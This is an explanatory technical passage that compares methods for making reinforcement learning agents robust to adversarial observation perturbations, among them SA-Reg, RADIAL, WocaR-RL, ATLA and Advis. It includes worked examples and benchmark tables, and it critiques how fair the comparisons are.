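$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x-0.9), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

When x is 0.5, the output is 0.6. If η is 0.1, the attacker can choose any x from 0.4 to 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3, and h₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. These bounds hold for every attack of this size, and computing them takes only a constant factor longer than running the network once.

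The range is too wide because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach their highest values at the same x. The output stays between 0.55 and 0.7. For PPO, SA-Reg grows with the square of the largest shift in the output, so assuming a shift of 0.3 when the largest possible one is 0.1 makes the penalty nine times too large. Researchers use tighter methods, but the ranges they compute are usually still somewhat too wide.

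For DQN, the penalty uses these bounds to keep the best action's Q-value above the others under every allowed perturbation. In Pong, the bounds proved that no change of one brightness level could alter any of the trained agent's actions. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they proved this for 47.5% of the agent's actions. That agent scored about as much under attack as without one, so a missing proof doesn't mean that an attack would succeed.

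### From safe outputs to safe returns

SA-Reg penalises a change in behaviour regardless of what the action leads to. RADIAL, a method from 2021, also takes the action's outcome into account. As Andam and colleagues describe it, RADIAL uses the bounds to calculate action probabilities under a worst-case attack, which makes each good action as unlikely as possible and each bad action as likely as possible. It then trains the agent on the usual PPO objective with these probabilities.

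Suppose the agent took an action with probability 0.5, and the action did better than expected by 2. After a proposed update, the action would have a probability of 0.6 on the true observation, but an attacker could push this down to 0.4. PPO scores the update at (0.6/0.5) × 2 = 2.4, while RADIAL scores it at (0.4/0.5) × 2 = 1.6. The agent improves RADIAL's score by making good actions likely even under attack. (PPO also limits the effect of large changes in probability, which doesn't matter here.)

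Neither penalty directly asks what further attacks would do later in the episode. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. An agent on that route can behave almost identically under attack and still hit the bomb, because a slight change of direction is enough. WocaR-RL therefore trains a separate network to estimate the return under continued attack:

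$$Q_{worst}(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} Q_{worst}(s',a')$$

This is the ordinary Q-value recursion with a minimum in place of the maximum. The set $A_{adv}(s')$ contains the actions that, according to the network bounds, an allowed perturbation could make the agent choose in the next state. Suppose three actions in the next state have worst-case values of 9, 6 and 1, and the attacker can induce only the first two. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94. If loose bounds wrongly included the third action, the target would fall to 1.99. Slack in the bounds therefore makes the estimate too pessimistic.

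The estimate needs only the true states, actions and rewards that the agent has already recorded, including old ones. WocaR-RL then trains the agent to prefer actions whose worst-case and ordinary values are both high, so it can learn to avoid the route past the bomb without being attacked there.

### Paying for a learned adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) take the opposite approach. When the agent's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary observes the true state, chooses a perturbation and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Their method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary and the agent, as RARL does. The adversary perturbs every step, so ATLA is blanket perturbation with p = 1. It also needs fresh episodes for training the adversary as well as the agent.

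They trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps and SA-Reg agents for 2 million on three of their four robots. On the fourth, Ant, they trained all agents for 10 million steps. They don't state whether the totals for ATLA include the adversary's steps. The table shows the lowest returns they found under attack. "Memory" means that the agent's network can use earlier observations, which may help it work out the true state when the current observation is false.

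| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA-Reg | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

The paper states that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-Reg on Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged walker), but in its own figures SA-Reg does better on all four robots and uses fewer steps on three of them. The combination in the last row is the most robust on every robot. We can't tell how much of that robustness comes from the adversary, because the experiment didn't include an agent with memory and SA-Reg but no adversary.

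PA-ATLA makes the adversary's task easier by having it choose the action it wants the agent to take. A version of FGSM then searches for a perturbation that produces that action. On Ant, the adversary has to choose 8 numbers instead of 111, but it still needs its own episodes.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, WocaR-RL needed about half as many steps to converge as RADIAL, ATLA or PA-ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about three quarters as many on Ant. On Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent earned 20% more reward than the PA-ATLA agent under the strongest attack, after about half as many steps. This comparison comes closer to measuring sample efficiency than most of the evidence on selective perturbation, because it counts the steps each method took to converge. But the methods converged to different levels of robustness, so it doesn't show how many steps each needs to reach the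 same level.

### Reweighting ordinary episodes

Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, estimates the return under attack without a learned adversary or WocaR-RL's extra network. It relies on importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy collected. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent completes a batch of episodes with true observations.
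2. For each recorded action, the algorithm calculates a worst-case probability by RADIAL's rule, which is as low as possible for a good action and as high as possible for a bad one.
3. It divides this by the probability the action had when the agent took it, and multiplies the ratios along the episode to get a weight.
4. It multiplies each episode's return by its weight and averages the results, which gives an estimate of the return under attack.
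5. It updates the agent to improve both the ordinary PPO objective and this estimate.

For N episodes, the weight of episode i and the estimate are

$$\rho_i = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi_{worst}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat J_{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i R_i$$

Consider an agent that has to push a cart twice. It makes the good push with probability 0.8 each time, and the bounds show that an attacker could reduce this to 0.5. The return is 10 for two good pushes, 4 for one and 0 for none. A good push then contributes a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a bad push contributes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In 100 typical episodes without an attack:

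| Episode | Number | Return | Weight | Total of return × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good pushes | 64 | 10 | 0.39 | 250 |
| One good push | 32 | 4 | 1.56 | 200 |
| No good push | 4 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |

The nominal return averages 7.68. The weighted total is 450, so the estimated return under attack is 4.5. A direct calculation gives the same result: an attacked agent would make two good pushes 25% of the time and one good push 50% of the time, for an expected return of 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. The ordinary episodes contained enough mistakes to estimate the return under attack without exposing the agent to the attack.

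The method becomes unreliable in long episodes because the ratios multiply. If every ratio in a 1,000-step episode is 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004, and if every ratio is 1.01, it is about 21,000. A single episode can then dominate the average. Andam and colleagues take several measures against this:

- They start with a perturbation size of zero and reach the full size only after 75% of training, which keeps the worst-case probabilities close to the ordinary ones while the agent is still fragile.
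- They calculate weights over short stretches of an episode.
- They can weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it.
- They can divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance.

The version that combined the last two had by far the lowest variance in their tests.

These measures don't address another problem, which is that the worst-case probabilities may not belong to any real policy. Suppose an attacker can reduce the probabilities of two good actions to 0.2 and 0.1, and raise the probability of the only bad action to 0.5. RADIAL's rule uses all three figures, although they add up to 0.8 instead of 1 and may not all result from the same false observation. The rule also judges actions by their value without an attack, which can differ from their value under continued attack.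 Andam and colleagues describe some of their estimates of worst-case performance as unbiased, but that would require a proper worst-case policy. The estimates are better understood as a training signal whose effectiveness has to be tested.

### Six methods and 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues also tested Advis and four other methods in the benchmark where they retested WocaR-RL. They used three random seeds per method, trained each agent for 2 million steps, and then tested it against 2,328 learned attackers. Of these, 1,296 used PA-ATLA's type of adversary, 600 used ATLA's, and 432 used a Q-network trained to guide attacks. Based on their settings, training the attackers for one agent took about 4 billion environment steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the agent's own training took.

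Each pair of figures in the table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under attack. The step counts include the adversary's steps, which the ATLA pseudocode counts separately from the agent's. Training times are for half-cheetah, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Steps (millions) | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 2 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
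| RADIAL | 2 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 2 | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
| ATLA | 4 | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| Advis | 2 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

Advis has the highest worst-case return under attack on every robot, and it uses half as many total steps as the methods that train an adversary. Its training time was 1.4 with batches about the same size as those of the other methods. With larger batches it was 0.7, less than ordinary PPO, but that reflects the batch size more than the method.

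The extra robustness lowers nominal return. On Hopper, Advis scores 441 points more than SA-Reg under the worst attack but 955 points less without an attack. Its average return is therefore higher only if the worst attack occurs in more than 68% of episodes. The threshold is also 68% on Walker2d, compared with PA-ATLA, but only 28% on half-cheetah, compared with SA-Reg. Someone who can't accept a single bad failure would weigh the figures differently.

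Some of Advis's leads are also small. On half-cheetah, Advis is 83 points ahead of RADIAL, but returns vary by several hundred between episodes. RADIAL's agent loses almost nothing to any attacker there, though its nominal return is the lowest of the six. On Walker2d, SA-Reg's worst result comes from a small number of attackers, and SA-Reg does better than Advis if we average over more than the worst 2% of attackers. With another learning algorithm, A3C, the lowest returns on Hopper under one type of attack were practically tied, at 996 for Advis, 992 for SA-Reg and 955 for RADIAL.

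In the benchmark, using more environment steps did not consistently make agents more robust. PA-ATLA came second on Walker2d, so its adversary's 2 million steps may have helped there. On the other two robots, both methods with a learned adversary did worse than SA-Reg, which used half as many steps in total.

### Rivals without their usual support

The competing methods in the benchmark differ from the originals. For example, Andam and colleagues' version of RADIAL follows the published formula, while the original code uses a different one. More importantly, they ran the other methods without SA-Reg, which earlier work had often added. In the 2021 experiments, adding SA-Reg to ATLA with memory raised its return under attack on Ant from 716 to 3,765.

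Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such gains in their paper on regularization. They derive upper bounds on how much return an agent can lose under attack. Each bound has RADIAL's or WocaR-RL's objective as one term and SA-Reg's penalty as a second. An agent trained on the first term alone can still lose a lot of return through the second. The benchmark measures these methods separately, and some may do much better in combination. This may partly explain why WocaR-RL finished far behind PA-ATLA on Walker2d, although Liang and colleagues had found it 20% ahead.

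The equal budget may also have ended training too early for some methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their ATLA agents with memory and SA-Reg at several points in training. Between 2 million steps and the end of training at 5 million, the hopper's return under one strong attack rose from 631 to 2,244, the walker's from 1,744 to 3,239, and half-cheetah's from 3,986 to 4,806. An agent trained for only 2 million steps in total, with settings chosen for that length, might do better than these intermediate versions. Andam and colleagues left out a seventh method, ACoE, because it hadn't converged after 2 million steps.

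Short training can't explain all the low scores. SA-Reg's worst return on Walker2d fell from 2,908 in the 2021 experiments to 401 in the benchmark, although its agents trained for 2 million steps in both. The larger set of attackers, the new implementation or a newer version of the simulator could have contributed. On half-cheetah, SA-Reg scored higher in the benchmark than in 2021, while ATLA without memory fell from 2,170 to 343. Short training is a more plausible explanation for that drop.

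Another reason for doubt is that Andam and colleagues picked the settings for each method that performed best against the full set of attackers, then reported performance against the same set. This favours methods with more settings to try. They tried 135 combinations for Advis and at most 72 for SA-Reg or RADIAL, though they tried more for WocaR-RL, which didn't benefit much. A fairer test would use one set of attackers to choose the settings and another to score the methods. It would also plot worst return under attack against total environment steps, to show whether a method learns more slowly but ends up more robust.

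### Even treatment without extra steps

SA-Reg and RADIAL treat states as evenly as blanket perturbation does, but neither adds environment steps. In the 2020 experiments, the humanoid trained with SA-Reg for 10 million steps had higher returns, both with and without attacks, than the one trained ordinarily for the same number of steps.

Treating states evenly therefore needn't require extra samples. Blanket perturbation's need for them could instead come from the agent acting on false observations, making mistakes that change the rest of the episode, and learning from the results. A penalty avoids all three. It can still increase the number of samples needed if it slows the agent's learning of the task itself, as an overly heavy penalty probably would.

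Concentrating a penalty on critical states, as WocaR-RL's state weight does, might still produce more robustness from the same experience. But skipping the penalty calculation in ordinary states would save only computing time. In Andam and colleagues' timings, calculating the network bounds took about 27% of SA-Reg's training time on half-cheetah, so calculating them only in critical states might shorten training by about a quarter, with the same number of environment steps.
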